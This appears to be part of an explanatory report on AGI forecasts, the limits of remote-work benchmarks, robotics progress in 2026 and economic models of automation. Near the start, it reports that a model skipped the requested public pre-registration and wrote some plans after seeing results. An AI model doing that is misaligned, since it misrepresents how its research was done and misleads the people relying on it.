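- He asked it to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It built a website covering all 35 major works on the syllabus, and neither Mollick's own checks nor other AI systems found a major error.
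- He asked for an original study in entrepreneurship. It found that company registrations rose about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell about 17% when the United Kingdom raised its fee from £12 to £50.

Mollick judged the business plan impressive by the standards of his MBA students and thought the study was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. The model's weaknesses were mostly in judgement. Its first version of the Auden course was accurate but joyless, its second was a childish game, and it gave confident readings of poems without checking what Auden had said about them. The study ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had asked it to register its plans publicly in advance, but it didn't, and it wrote some of them after seeing earlier results. It hadn't noticed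 the faults in the Auden course itself, though it corrected them in minutes once Mollick pointed them out.

This is one person's experience with projects he chose, and he hadn't fully checked the study himself. He also stopped the business before it started trading, so the test showed that Fable 5.2 can plan a company but not whether it can run one. Still, his complaint about judgement matches Epoch AI's, even though the two used quite different tasks. "Almost" seems fair under Mollick's definition, because the results were close to expert work with his feedback, but it would be too generous under a definition that requires the system to work unsupervised.

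### What 41% leaves out

The Remote Labor Index covers only work that suits a standard test. Mazeika and colleagues excluded categories that inherently involve dealing with clients, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. They also excluded open-ended roles that last for months, jobs that touch a client's live systems, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They excluded most legal work because of private information. This left 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work.

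The largest omission from the three tests that Brand and Burnham reviewed is probably talking to clients. Freelancers ask questions, show drafts and find out halfway through that the client wanted something else, but each test gives the AI one prompt and grades one set of results. The scores don't measure whether Fable 5.2 would ask a client the right questions, and letting it ask might well raise its success rate.

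The tests also leave out most of what an employee knows about a firm, such as which rules people actually follow, what the company is trying to do this year, and why an earlier project failed. Epoch AI's test comes closest to including this knowledge, because it gives the model a new employee's context. But new employees usually perform worst on their first day, and one attempt at each task can't show whether a model would improve over six months as a person does.

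Because of these omissions, it is wrong to say that AI can do 41% of remote work. Suppose, as a made-up example, that self-contained projects like those on the index accounted for a tenth of all pay for remote-capable work. Passing 41% of them would then cover about 4% of that pay, if the passes were spread evenly over cheap and expensive projects. The index would not measure the other 90%. AI might be able to do most of it, as it can with much content writing, or very little, as may be true of managing a team.

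Fable 5.2 passed 41% of projects, but that doesn't mean it could replace 41% of the freelancers who do them. A client who gave it ten projects would get about four usable results, and somebody would have to find out which ones they were. Using it can still be worthwhile, since judges needed 11 minutes to check work that took a professional 29 hours. But the judges had a finished professional version for comparison, which a real client wouldn't have.

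Brand and Burnham expect even very high scores on such tests to change jobs more than remove them, with people spending more of their time planning, delegating and checking. They compare this to programmers, who now hand much of the writing of code to AI agents. They made that prediction when the top score was 4%, but their reasoning still applies at 41%, because the projects are no closer to being whole jobs. AI can now do more of the work once a person has written the brief, though. For many kinds of design, audio and data work, a client can now reasonably try an AI system first and hire a professional if the result isn't good enough.

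## How much earlier does AGI arrive if physical work is left out?

Leaving out physical work probably brings the date of AGI forward by a few years, but none of the main forecasts isolates the effect. The closest comparison is between two Metaculus forecasts. In late October 2026, the median forecast was 3 September 2027 for "weakly general AI", which has no robotics test, and 8 November 2030 for the "first general AI system", which includes one. The gap is a little over three years.

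The gap has been shrinking. In July the two dates were August 2028 and October 2032, just over four years apart. A copy of the Metaculus page that Longterm Wiki saved in March gave September 2032 for the wider milestone, so forecasters barely changed that date for four months, then moved it two years earlier over the next three.

Three years could be too high an estimate of the time physical work adds, because the wider question also includes exam and programming tests, as Longterm Wiki notes. It could also be too low, because the question's robotics test, assembling a model car, covers very little physical work. The forecast is also very uncertain, and its middle half for the wider milestone runs from March 2028 to October 2036.

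Forecasts on another Metaculus question cast some doubt on the three-year gap. Forecasters there expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, about 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027, that is roughly January 2030, ten months before the forecast date for the system that can assemble the model car. Forecasters may expect robots to lag that far behind thinking, but it is more likely that few of them checked one answer against the other, since only 357 people answered the superintelligence question and about 1,900 answered the one with the robotics test.

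### Forecasts for thinking work alone

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, publishes dates only for cognitive milestones. One is the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

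In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed AI development. This milestone is harder to reach than the automated coder. It requires that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

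They changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't surprise it, so their revision depends heavily on a rough number. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He treats AI that can do all digital tasks as a further step, which he thinks could also happen that year.

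That further step matters for a computer-work definition because AI research is one occupation, and a system could replace the people in it while remaining a poor lawyer or editor. In the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, three forecasters gave median dates for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs, and their answers differed by up to 36 years. Kokotajlo's median was 2027, Ajeya Cotra's was 2036 and Ege Erdil's was 2063.

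Some forecasts don't say whether AGI must be able to do physical work. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether this prediction can be scored, points out that Benaich's report doesn't define AGI. The prediction therefore can't help show how leaving out physical work changes the date.

| Milestone | Work covered | Date of forecast | Expected date |
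|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, superhuman AI researcher | AI research | November 2026 | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | A set of tests, none robotic | October 2026 | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | A set of tests, one robotic | October 2026 | November 2030 |
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | All tasks | 2023 | 2047 |
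| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | Non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical occupations | April–May 2026 | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labour | All occupations | 2023 | 2116 |

### Two dates for the same work, 69 years apart

The AI Impacts survey has two questions about the same work, one framed in terms of tasks and the other in terms of occupations. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, the task version, by 2047, and of full automation of labour, the occupation version, by 2116. If that change in framing can move a date by 69 years, a three-year gap between two differently worded questions is weak evidence about how much physical work delays AGI.

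The same survey also shows how unstable such dates are. In one year, researchers brought their estimate for full automation of labour forward by 48 years, from 2164 to 2116, and their estimate for high-level machine intelligence forward by 13 years.

In an older survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, researchers expected AI to outperform people at driving a truck by 2027, working in retail by 2031, writing a bestselling book by 2049 and working as a surgeon by 2053. Surgery came last, but truck driving and retail came well before writing a bestseller, so as late as 2017 the field did not generally expect physical jobs to be automated last. It also expected AI to be able to write high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT could do so several years earlier.

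### Why does a narrower definition get a later date?

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median of 2050 for a definition that leaves out occupations that are mainly physical. Metaculus users gave 2030 for a milestone that includes a robot. We can't use the gap between these dates to estimate how much earlier AGI arrives without physical work, because it would imply that leaving out physical work delays AGI by 20 years.

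The panel's date is later mainly because its bar is higher, and much of the delay comes from requiring the system to meet the standard in "every" mainly non-physical occupation. Suppose there were 200 such occupations, and by some year the system had a 98% chance of meeting the standard in each one. If the chances were independent, the probability of meeting it in all 200 would be 0.98^200, or about 2%. The same system would almost certainly count as AGI under a definition that required only most occupations. Real occupations aren't independent, because a system that is good at accounting is probably good at auditing, so the true figure would be higher than 2%, but the date would still depend on the last occupation in which the system meets the standard.

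Among the panel's other conditions, requiring the system to be on sale makes the date later, while the generous cost limit makes it earlier.

The 2050 figure is also a conditional median, which assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median probability of that was 80%. Multiplying this by the 50% chance of arrival by 2050 under that assumption gives about a 40% chance overall, so the panel's unconditional median would be later than 2050.

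Panels of this kind have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and Todd says he did too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to expect AGI under the panel's definition before 2050, though a forecaster can underestimate 18 months of progress and still be right that the last few occupations will take a long time.

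To measure the gap cleanly, a survey would have to ask the same people two questions that differed only in whether physical work was included. The questions would need the same threshold, human standard and cost limit, and they would have to both cover what AI could do or both cover what employers actually use it for. Without such a pair of questions, the best guide to the gap is progress in robotics.

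### Reasons to expect a long lag

Moravec's paradox is the main theoretical reason to expect AGI sooner if physical work is left out. The roboticist Hans Moravec explained it by evolution. Animals have been under pressure to see, balance and grasp for hundreds of millions of years, while people have done written arithmetic for a few thousand. The skills that feel effortless therefore depend on the most biological machinery, and engineers have to rebuild all of it.

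The lag between desk work and physical work could be short even if Moravec's paradox holds, depending on how quickly computing gets cheaper. Suppose a physical task needs 1,000 times as much computing as an equally valuable desk task, in line with the gap assumed in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues at Apple, 2026) cites estimates that the cost of a given level of AI capability has fallen about tenfold a year. At that rate, the lag would be three years. If costs halved every two years instead, closing the gap would take ten halvings, or 20 years.

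Robots also have less to learn from. Language models learned from text that people had already written for other purposes, but hardly anyone records the positions and forces of their hands while they cook or fix a tap, so robotics teams have to make that data. Cuarto Poder's *Dan cuerpo a Openclaw* describes a cheap kit with two arms. A person moves one arm with a grip and a trigger, the other copies it, and a model learns to link what the camera sees to the movements. Collecting an hour of data this way takes at least an hour of somebody's time.

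Robots also run into problems that are hard to plan for. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* collects examples from robotics companies. One firm's robot had learned to walk on almost every surface but tripped on an unusually rough carpet, so the team bought a pile of carpets. Another firm's older robots sometimes shut down while crouching because a chip had flexed out of position. More intelligence might have helped with the carpet but would have done little to prevent the shutdowns.

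### Reasons to expect a short lag

AI systems that are good at computer work could speed up robotics, because much of robotics is computer work, such as writing control software, designing parts, running simulations and training models. If AI researchers are among the first people AI replaces, as the AI Futures Project expects, very capable AI could be helping roboticists soon afterwards.

This is already happening on a small scale. Cuarto Poder describes people who spent hours trying to connect and calibrate their robot arm and nearly destroyed its motors with the wrong settings. An AI agent then configured the arm, wrote a program that found and gripped a red ball, and helped train another model to pick up particular objects. The article also quotes the roboticist Ken Goldberg, who thinks AI coding could combine the reliability of conventional engineering with the flexibility of newer robot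 models.

Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* gives a more precise example from Robocurve, a start-up that tests robots. Robocurve had OpenAI's Astra model steer real robot arms to stand three bottles upright, then gave the model new control tools built with OpenAI's coding agent. The tools let the model change its speed and send several commands without waiting for another reply.

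| | Original controls | New controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average AI cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

Better software therefore cut the cost by a factor of 13 with no improvement in the AI model. If a person paid $20 an hour needs ten seconds to stand up three bottles, the job costs about 6 cents, so the robot still costs over 200 times as much. If the robot's cost fell tenfold every year, it would match the person's in a bit more than two years.

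A third reason to expect a short lag, based on newer evidence, is that language models can now steer robots directly, without any training on robot data. If general models keep getting better at this, robots might improve as fast as AI does at desk work, and the shortage of robot data would matter much less.

Few forecasts give a date for physical work. According to Robocurve's profile on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, the leading AI laboratories are aiming for general-purpose robots by 2028. That would be about a year after the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher. But the 2028 date is a target rather than a forecast, and Robocurve has an incentive to say robots are coming soon because it sells robot tests.

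### How good were robots in 2026?

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tests how well robots handle objects, using 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. In one task, the robot must pick the object on a conveyor belt that matches one that passed earlier. In July 2026, the best of 30 specialist robot models succeeded in 8.8% of attempts. Expert human operators, steering the same simulated arms with virtual-reality equipment, succeeded in 76.0%.

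The results were very different by November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a general model rather than a specialist robot model, scored 64.9%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%. Anthropic claims, in a passage quoted by thezvi, that Fable 5.2 beat every other leading general model that ran with the same control software, and most systems built specifically for robots. This implies that some specialist systems did better than Fable 5.2, so they had also improved a great deal since July.

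An overall score doesn't show which tasks a model can do. Understanding Robots found that Astra did very well on tasks that needed knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, and badly on precise ones, such as inserting tubes into a rack. Specialist models had the opposite strengths. Astra briefly led the leaderboard because enough of the 42 tasks tested knowledge, and a couple more precision tasks might have put another model on top. The same could apply to Fable 5.2, so its score of 64.9% may reflect its understanding more than its physical precision.

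The Apple team got even higher results on RoboDojo by letting a model practise. Bagherieh and colleagues connected general AI models to robots through software called AMP1, which gives the model camera images and lets it write code and command the arms directly, with no built-in skills for grasping or placing. Without practice, the system succeeded in 26.4% of attempts on RoboDojo's tasks. After practising each task and keeping notes on what worked, it succeeded in 84.1% of attempts on new arrangements of the objects. That is higher than the human operators' 76.0%, though the two teams may not have averaged the tasks in the same way. Nobody retrained the model between attempts, so it improved only through its notes.

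The Apple results also support the idea that general progress in AI carries over to robots. On RoboLab-120, another set of simulated tasks, the same software succeeded in 35.2% of attempts with Claude Opus 4.5 and 82.8% with the later Opus 5.5. The software matters too, since another team's system, also running Opus 5.5, had a success rate of only 25.3% on a 30-task part of the same benchmark.

Humanoid robots were much less capable. In November 2026 the firm Artificial Analysis had nine general AI models control a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands, after five practice runs on each task. According to Laurente-Ticong, the newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first with 71.0 out of 100, followed by Fable 5.2 with 57.5. These scores include partial credit. All nine models could steer the robot around a warehouse without disturbing the packages, but none put any laundry into the washing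 machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they racked five dishes in total. The robots mostly failed at grasping. Every time one got a box onto a shelf, it had squeezed the box between its palms without using its fingers.

### Does success in simulation carry over to real robots?

It seems to on simple tabletop tasks. Bagherieh and colleagues tested their system on a real robot arm with a two-fingered gripper. They ran 12 tasks nine times each and compared the system with two specialist robot models, π0.5 and FLUX 3 Action. The table shows four of the tasks and the total.

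| Task | π0.5 | FLUX 3 Action | AMP1 with Opus 5.5 | AMP1's average time when it succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the Rubik's cube to the left of the bowl | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 94 seconds |
| Pour the blue cubes onto the plate | 1 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 235 seconds |
| Put all the tools except the hammer in the right bin | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 403 seconds |
| Push four cubes into a straight row with a spatula | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 601 seconds |
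| All 12 tasks | 30 of 108 | 49 of 108 | 104 of 108 | 280 seconds |

The specialist models did about as well on the real arm as in simulation. π0.5 succeeded in 28.0% of attempts in the RoboLab-120 simulation and 27.8% on the real arm. FLUX 3 Action succeeded in 42.9% and 45.4%, respectively. The tasks were different, so some of the agreement is luck, but it suggests that simulations of tabletop work are reasonably accurate.

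The comparison favoured AMP1 in one way. When the arm hit something and stopped, AMP1 could make it recover and carry on, whereas the specialist models' attempts ended there. This probably explains some of the gap, but not the failures where the specialist models picked up the hammer they had been instructed to leave.

The system also did things nobody had programmed. When a book lay flat on a table and the gripper couldn't get hold of it, the model pushed it to the edge and grasped the part that stuck out. To pick up a fruit too wide to grip, it pinned the fruit against something heavier and slid the gripper underneath. These look like a general model's problem-solving skills applied to objects, as one would expect if intelligence developed for desk work carries over to robots.

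Bagherieh and colleagues don't claim that the system is practical yet. It spent about three-quarters of its time waiting for the model, and it took 94 seconds to move a cube to the left of a bowl, which a person could do in a few seconds. Such delays are tolerable when objects stay still but a much bigger problem when they move. In a test that Anthropic described in June 2026, Claude could position a robot dog behind a beach ball but couldn't steer the ball back to where it started, because that requires correcting every small drift as it happens. Human volunteers with little robotics experience also failed, but a researcher with more experience succeeded.

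Success in simulation may carry over less well to real robots on harder physical tasks. Chen and colleagues also ran ten of the specialist models from the RoboDojo paper on real robots, on 18 tasks that included inserting a charger, hanging mugs and capping a pen. The best model, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of 180 attempts, while human operators succeeded every time. π0.5 also had the highest success rate of the ten in simulation, but InternVLA-A1, which came eighth in simulation, came second on the real robots. With success rates this low, a few lucky attempts can change the rankings, so they are only a rough guide. Chen and colleagues warn that simulation can't fully reproduce contact between objects, errors in the robot's movements or noise in its cameras. These matter most in the precise work on which general models are weakest.

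The evidence from 2026 favours a lag of a few years rather than several decades, at least for a robot that can do many kinds of physical work slowly. The quick gains came from general models that improved for other reasons, and AI developers have repeatedly solved problems of cost and speed. Progress is less certain in grasping with fingers, working fast around moving people and fitting pipes in a cramped space, because the tabletop tests hardly cover these skills. A breakthrough in them could close the gap in a year or two, while persistent difficulty with hands could keep it open for ten.

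### Being able to do the work and having enough robots

Building robots takes time too, but this delays the use of AI more than it delays AGI. Most all-work definitions are based on what machines could do, so a few robots able to do every job would meet them, as long as the robots also met any cost limit in the definition.

Replacing the workers would take far longer. Official telework figures suggest that about 156 million people work in the United States, and Dingel and Neiman's estimate implies that roughly 98 million of them can't do their jobs from home. If one robot replaced one worker, taking over half of those jobs would need about 49 million robots. If factories made a million in the first year and doubled production every year, they would reach that total in the sixth year. At a constant million a year, it would take 49 years.

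## Would automating only remote work transform the economy?

Automating only remote work would probably raise American output to between 1.2 and 3 times its current level. Even the low end equals about nine years of growth at the usual 2% a year. Estimates of hundreds of times today's output assume that remote work can substitute for roofing, nursing and cooking far more easily than the evidence suggests.

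### An equation for the whole economy

Matthew Barnett, who did the Epoch AI analysis that labelled 34% of tasks as remote, went on to estimate what automating them would do to output. He used a production function, an equation that turns amounts of work into an amount of output:

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1−α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- Y is total output.
- R is the amount of remote work and N the amount of all other work.
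- A is the general level of technology.
- α is the weight of remote work in production. Barnett sets it at 0.34, which leaves 0.66 for other work.
- ρ controls how easily one kind of work can replace the other.

Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), instead of ρ. If σ is below 1, the scarcer kind of work limits output. If σ is above 1, enough of one kind can make up for a shortage of the other.

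Setting R, N and A to 1 makes the bracket 0.34 + 0.66 = 1, so today's output is 1 and every later result is a multiple of it. Barnett then treats AI that can do remote work as a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in R.

Suppose first that the two kinds of work are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.5. Then ρ = 1 − 1/0.5 = −1, and the equation becomes Y = 1/(0.34/R + 0.66/N). Ten times as much remote work raises output to 1/(0.034 + 0.66), or 1.44 times today's, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.51. With unlimited remote work, the first term falls to zero and output reaches its limit of 1/0.66, or about 1.5 times today's. Most of the gain comes from the first tenfold increase, because after that there aren't enough people doing everything else.

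Displaced workers can raise this ceiling by moving into in-person jobs. In the model, 34 of every 100 workers do remote work and 66 do other work. If half of the 34 move, as Barnett assumes, the number doing other work grows to 83. N then rises to 83/66, or 1.26, and output can reach at most 1.26/0.66, or about 1.9 times today's, which Barnett describes as a doubling.

The ceiling is higher if α is the 46% of wages that goes to remote-capable jobs. Output can then reach at most 1/0.54, or 1.85 times today's, if no displaced workers move to the remaining jobs. If half of them move and are as productive as their old pay implies, N rises to 77/54 and the ceiling to 2.6 times today's output. That productivity assumption is probably generous, since an accountant retraining as a roofer won't earn an accountant's pay at first. Counting workers equally instead of weighting them by pay, with 37% of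 jobs remote-capable, gives 2.4 times.

Now suppose the two kinds of work replace each other very easily, with an elasticity of 10, so that ρ is 0.9. If R rises to 1,000, then R^ρ is about 501. Multiplying by 0.34 and adding 0.66 gives 171, and raising that to the power 1/0.9 gives about 300 times today's output. In this case, in-person work and the number of people who move into it barely matter.

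The table repeats the sum for other elasticities, with α at 0.34 and nobody moving. Each figure is a multiple of today's output.

| Elasticity | 100 times the remote work | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 16 | 130 | No limit |
| 4 | 26 | 240 | No limit |
| 10 | 31 | 300 | No limit |

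Raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 2 changes the answer nearly a hundredfold, while raising it from 4 to 10 changes it by a quarter. Economists therefore disagree mostly about whether the elasticity is above or below 1.

### What is the thousandth accountant worth?

One way to judge these elasticities is by what they imply about the value of an hour's work. In Barnett's equation, the value of one more hour of remote work changes in proportion to (Y/R)^(1/σ). At an elasticity of 10, with 1,000 times the remote work and 303 times the output, that value is multiplied by 0.303^0.1, or 0.89. With a thousand times as many accountants, programmers and call-centre agents, another hour of their work would still be worth 89% of what it is today.

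Automating the work people now do remotely seems unlikely to transform the economy, because demand for that work is limited. A company has only so many accounts to audit, for example. A transformation is more plausible if AI workers turned to things people would buy in almost any quantity, such as better medicines, but these also require in-person work in laboratories, clinical trials and nursing.

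At an elasticity of 0.5, by contrast, an additional hour of remote work becomes almost worthless, and remote work's share of income falls from 34% to about 0.05%, much as farming's share fell after farmers got machines.

The wages of in-person workers differ little between the two cases, rising about 2.3 times at an elasticity of 0.5 and about 1.8 times at an elasticity of 10. Almost all of the extra output in Barnett's optimistic case goes to the owners of the AI systems, so in-person workers such as plumbers would not earn more in that case.

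### Where the elasticities come from

Barnett's high estimate of the elasticity is based mainly on the pandemic, when about a third of American workers began working remotely. He reasons that output should have collapsed if remote and in-person work were poor substitutes. Instead it fell by about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that fall could be due to the millions of people who stopped working altogether. When he fitted the equation to American data since 2008, he got an elasticity of 12.9, which he says to take "with a huge grain of salt".

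Barnett also considers another explanation, that many in-person tasks could always have been done remotely with little loss. In that case, the pandemic shows that the remote share is large but gives little evidence about the elasticity. He thinks this shouldn't change the conclusion, because a larger share also means more work for AI to take over. That is only partly right. If 60% of work could be done remotely and the elasticity were 0.5, output could rise to at most 1/0.4, or 2.5 times today's level, which is a large increase but far less than 300 times.

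Barnett's second source is research on how easily employers can replace unskilled workers with skilled ones. A review of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that most were between 1 and 3, and that the true value might be nearer 4 because journals had favoured low estimates. He uses this research as a stand-in because remote jobs tend to need a degree.

This stand-in has an important weakness for studying AI, because graduates can also do physical work. When graduates are plentiful, some of them take jobs, such as stacking shelves, that used to go to people without degrees. This probably raises the measured elasticity. An AI system without a body can't take physical jobs like these, however many copies of it there are.

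Barnett took the low elasticity of 0.5 from food, the most pessimistic comparison he could think of. Other goods are poor substitutes for food, since extra housing or transport does little for a starving person. Barnett regards 0.5 as unrealistically low for remote work.

On this evidence, Barnett thinks it highly likely that automating remote work would more than double American output. He thinks a tenfold rise is probable and doesn't rule out a hundredfold one. Over a decade, a doubling would mean growth of about 7% a year, and a tenfold rise would mean more than 25% a year.

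Barnett calculates that ten billion digital workers running continuously would need computing power equivalent to about 250 million Nvidia H100 chips, which he thinks the industry could supply in the early 2030s. But if the elasticity of substitution between remote and other work is 0.5, most of the economic gain would need far fewer digital workers. It would come from increasing remote work to ten times today's level, which is roughly the output of 500 million people.

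The equation also assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. Barnett considers this conservative because more workers produce more ideas, which make everyone more productive.

### Can a high elasticity fall?

*Comment on Barnett (2025)*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025, accepts for the sake of argument that the elasticity is about 10 today. It objects that an elasticity describes how an economy responds to a small change from its current state, and that nobody has data on a thousandfold change.

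The critic shows this with a slightly more detailed model, in which consumers buy from an accounting firm and a bricklaying firm. Both firms use remote and in-person work, but the accounting firm relies more on remote work. There are now two ways to replace in-person work. Consumers can buy more accounting and less bricklaying, or each firm can use more remote work to produce the same thing.

The elasticity for the whole economy is a weighted average of these, and the weights change as remote work gets cheaper. At first consumers buy more from the accountants, so the average is high. But as remote work becomes nearly free, both firms spend almost all their money on in-person work. Further drops in the cost of remote work then hardly lower either firm's prices, and the average falls towards the low elasticity inside the firms.

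The critic ran the model with different settings, all of which start with an overall elasticity close to 10:

| Remote weight in accounting and in bricklaying | Elasticity between the two firms' products | Elasticity inside each firm | Starting elasticity | Output after a very large rise in remote work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% and 1% | 10 | 10 | 10 | About 300 times |
| 99% and 1% | 10 | 0.01 | 9.56 | About 50 times |
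| 75% and 25% | 44 | 0.01 | 10.14 | About 2.3 times |

A rough hand calculation reproduces the last result. An elasticity of 0.01 means that the accountants can hardly replace in-person work, so a quarter of what goes into their product has to stay in-person. With the critic's weights, in-person work is about 58% of the economy at the start. If remote work became free and every in-person worker joined the accounting firm, output could rise to 0.58/0.25, or about 2.3 times its starting level. In the middle row, the accountants need only 1% in-person work, so output grows much more before it stalls.

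The critic calls the model highly stylised. Its elasticity of 44 implies that consumers would treat an audit and a garden wall as almost interchangeable, which is absurd. The 2.3 is therefore not a forecast, but the model does show that measurements taken near today's economy could fit either a 300-fold rise or one that stalls at 2.3 times.

The critic also doubts that the elasticity is as high as 10. The tasks that moved online in 2020 were the easiest to move, so they provide little evidence about replacing a cleaner or a firefighter. Heavy US government spending also kept output up, independently of remote work. Both factors would make Barnett's estimate too high.

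Barnett's lower bound of 0.5 also has weak support. According to the critic, it comes from a paper on inflation in developing countries that more or less guessed the figure. Studies of how American industries replace one input with another have found values much closer to zero. One influential model uses 0.9 for consumers choosing between industries' products and 0.001 for firms choosing between the materials and services they buy from each other. If those figures are roughly right, shortages of in-person work would quickly hold back output.

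The critic points out that Barnett gives every task the same value, although many of the tasks AI could automate belong to well-paid jobs, so α should probably be above 0.34. This strengthens Barnett's case.

Barnett replied to the critic by email. He corrected his charts, which had used wrong starting values, and said he would let the share of displaced workers who change jobs vary. The critic welcomed this, because moving workers raises any ceiling in proportion. The critic reports no reply from him on the falling elasticity or the pandemic evidence, the two objections that matter most for the 300-fold figure.

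### Baumol's cost disease

The critic's argument belongs to a line of economics that goes back to the 1960s, when William Baumol noticed that a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes to perform as when it was written, while factories make far more per worker every decade. Musicians' pay has to keep up with factory pay to attract people to the profession, so concerts keep getting more expensive relative to manufactured goods. This effect is called Baumol's cost disease. Spending gradually shifts towards the work that improves slowest, and the growth of the whole economy comes to depend on how fast that work improves.

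Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). AI could automate the production of ideas as well as goods, which could in principle make growth explode. But as *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises their result, growth stays limited by the sectors that are essential and hard to improve. The limit goes away only if everything, including research, is automated. A computer-work definition of AGI leaves out many essential tasks that robots still do badly, so a system that only just met that definition would leave the limit in place.

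Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) estimates how much output would rise if AI did everything a remote worker could do. Jones and Tonetti assume that this is half of all paid work and that the AI is infinitely productive at it. Since about two-thirds of American output goes to workers as pay, AI would take over a third of the economy. Output would rise by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where s is that share. At their preferred elasticity, σ = 0.3, this is an 18% increase.

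This is the same ceiling as in Barnett's equation, and at an elasticity of 0.5 both calculations give 1.5 times. Jones and Tonetti also include capital, meaning buildings and machines, whereas Barnett's 34% is a share of work alone. If workers receive two-thirds of output, remote tasks account for only about 23% of it, and the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 falls from 1.5 to 1.3 times. With the 46% wage share, it falls from 1.85 to 1.44 times. Companies would respond by building more capital, which would recover some of the loss over time.

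Jones and Tonetti justify the low elasticity with research on how easily machines replace workers. One review found an average of 0.3, and recent studies found 0.4 to 0.7. These figures include the effect of companies automating new tasks, so Jones and Tonetti treat them as upper limits on how well one task can replace another.

Neither side has measured the elasticity of substitution between remote and in-person work. Barnett uses the elasticity between skilled and unskilled workers, who can do each other's jobs to some extent, and gets a number above 1. Jones and Tonetti use the elasticity between machines and workers and get a number below 1. Their number is probably the better guide to a system without a body, because the question is whether more of one task makes up for less of another, while Barnett's number also reflects workers' ability to switch jobs.

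Computers are perhaps the best historical test. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, and computers are in nearly every workplace. If computing replaced other inputs easily, the share of income paid for it should have grown enormously. That share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Jones and Tonetti point out that an elasticity of substitution below 1 predicts this pattern.

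### Ceilings and long-run growth

The 18% is a one-off gain, and later growth depends on whether automation spreads to other tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimated how much past growth came from machines improving at the same tasks and how much came from machines taking on new ones. They calculate that American business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023 if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, even if machines had kept improving at those tasks.

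That figure depends on a rough measurement. Jones and Tonetti used OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI model, to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. They call the numbers preliminary. If the true rate of automation were half the model's estimate, the improvement they attribute to machines would almost disappear.

They then simulated two futures. In the first, AI continues the automation of the past 75 years, and growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075. People in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been without the speed-up. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, so growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Growth becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

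Automating only computer work would leave some tasks to people. If machines never learned to do 5% of tasks, output could rise by a factor of 20^(0.3/0.7), or about 3.6, under Jones and Tonetti's formula. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the last 5%, which they assume is about 0.5% a year. Their examples of work that people will do for decades include rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, all of which require someone to be there in person.

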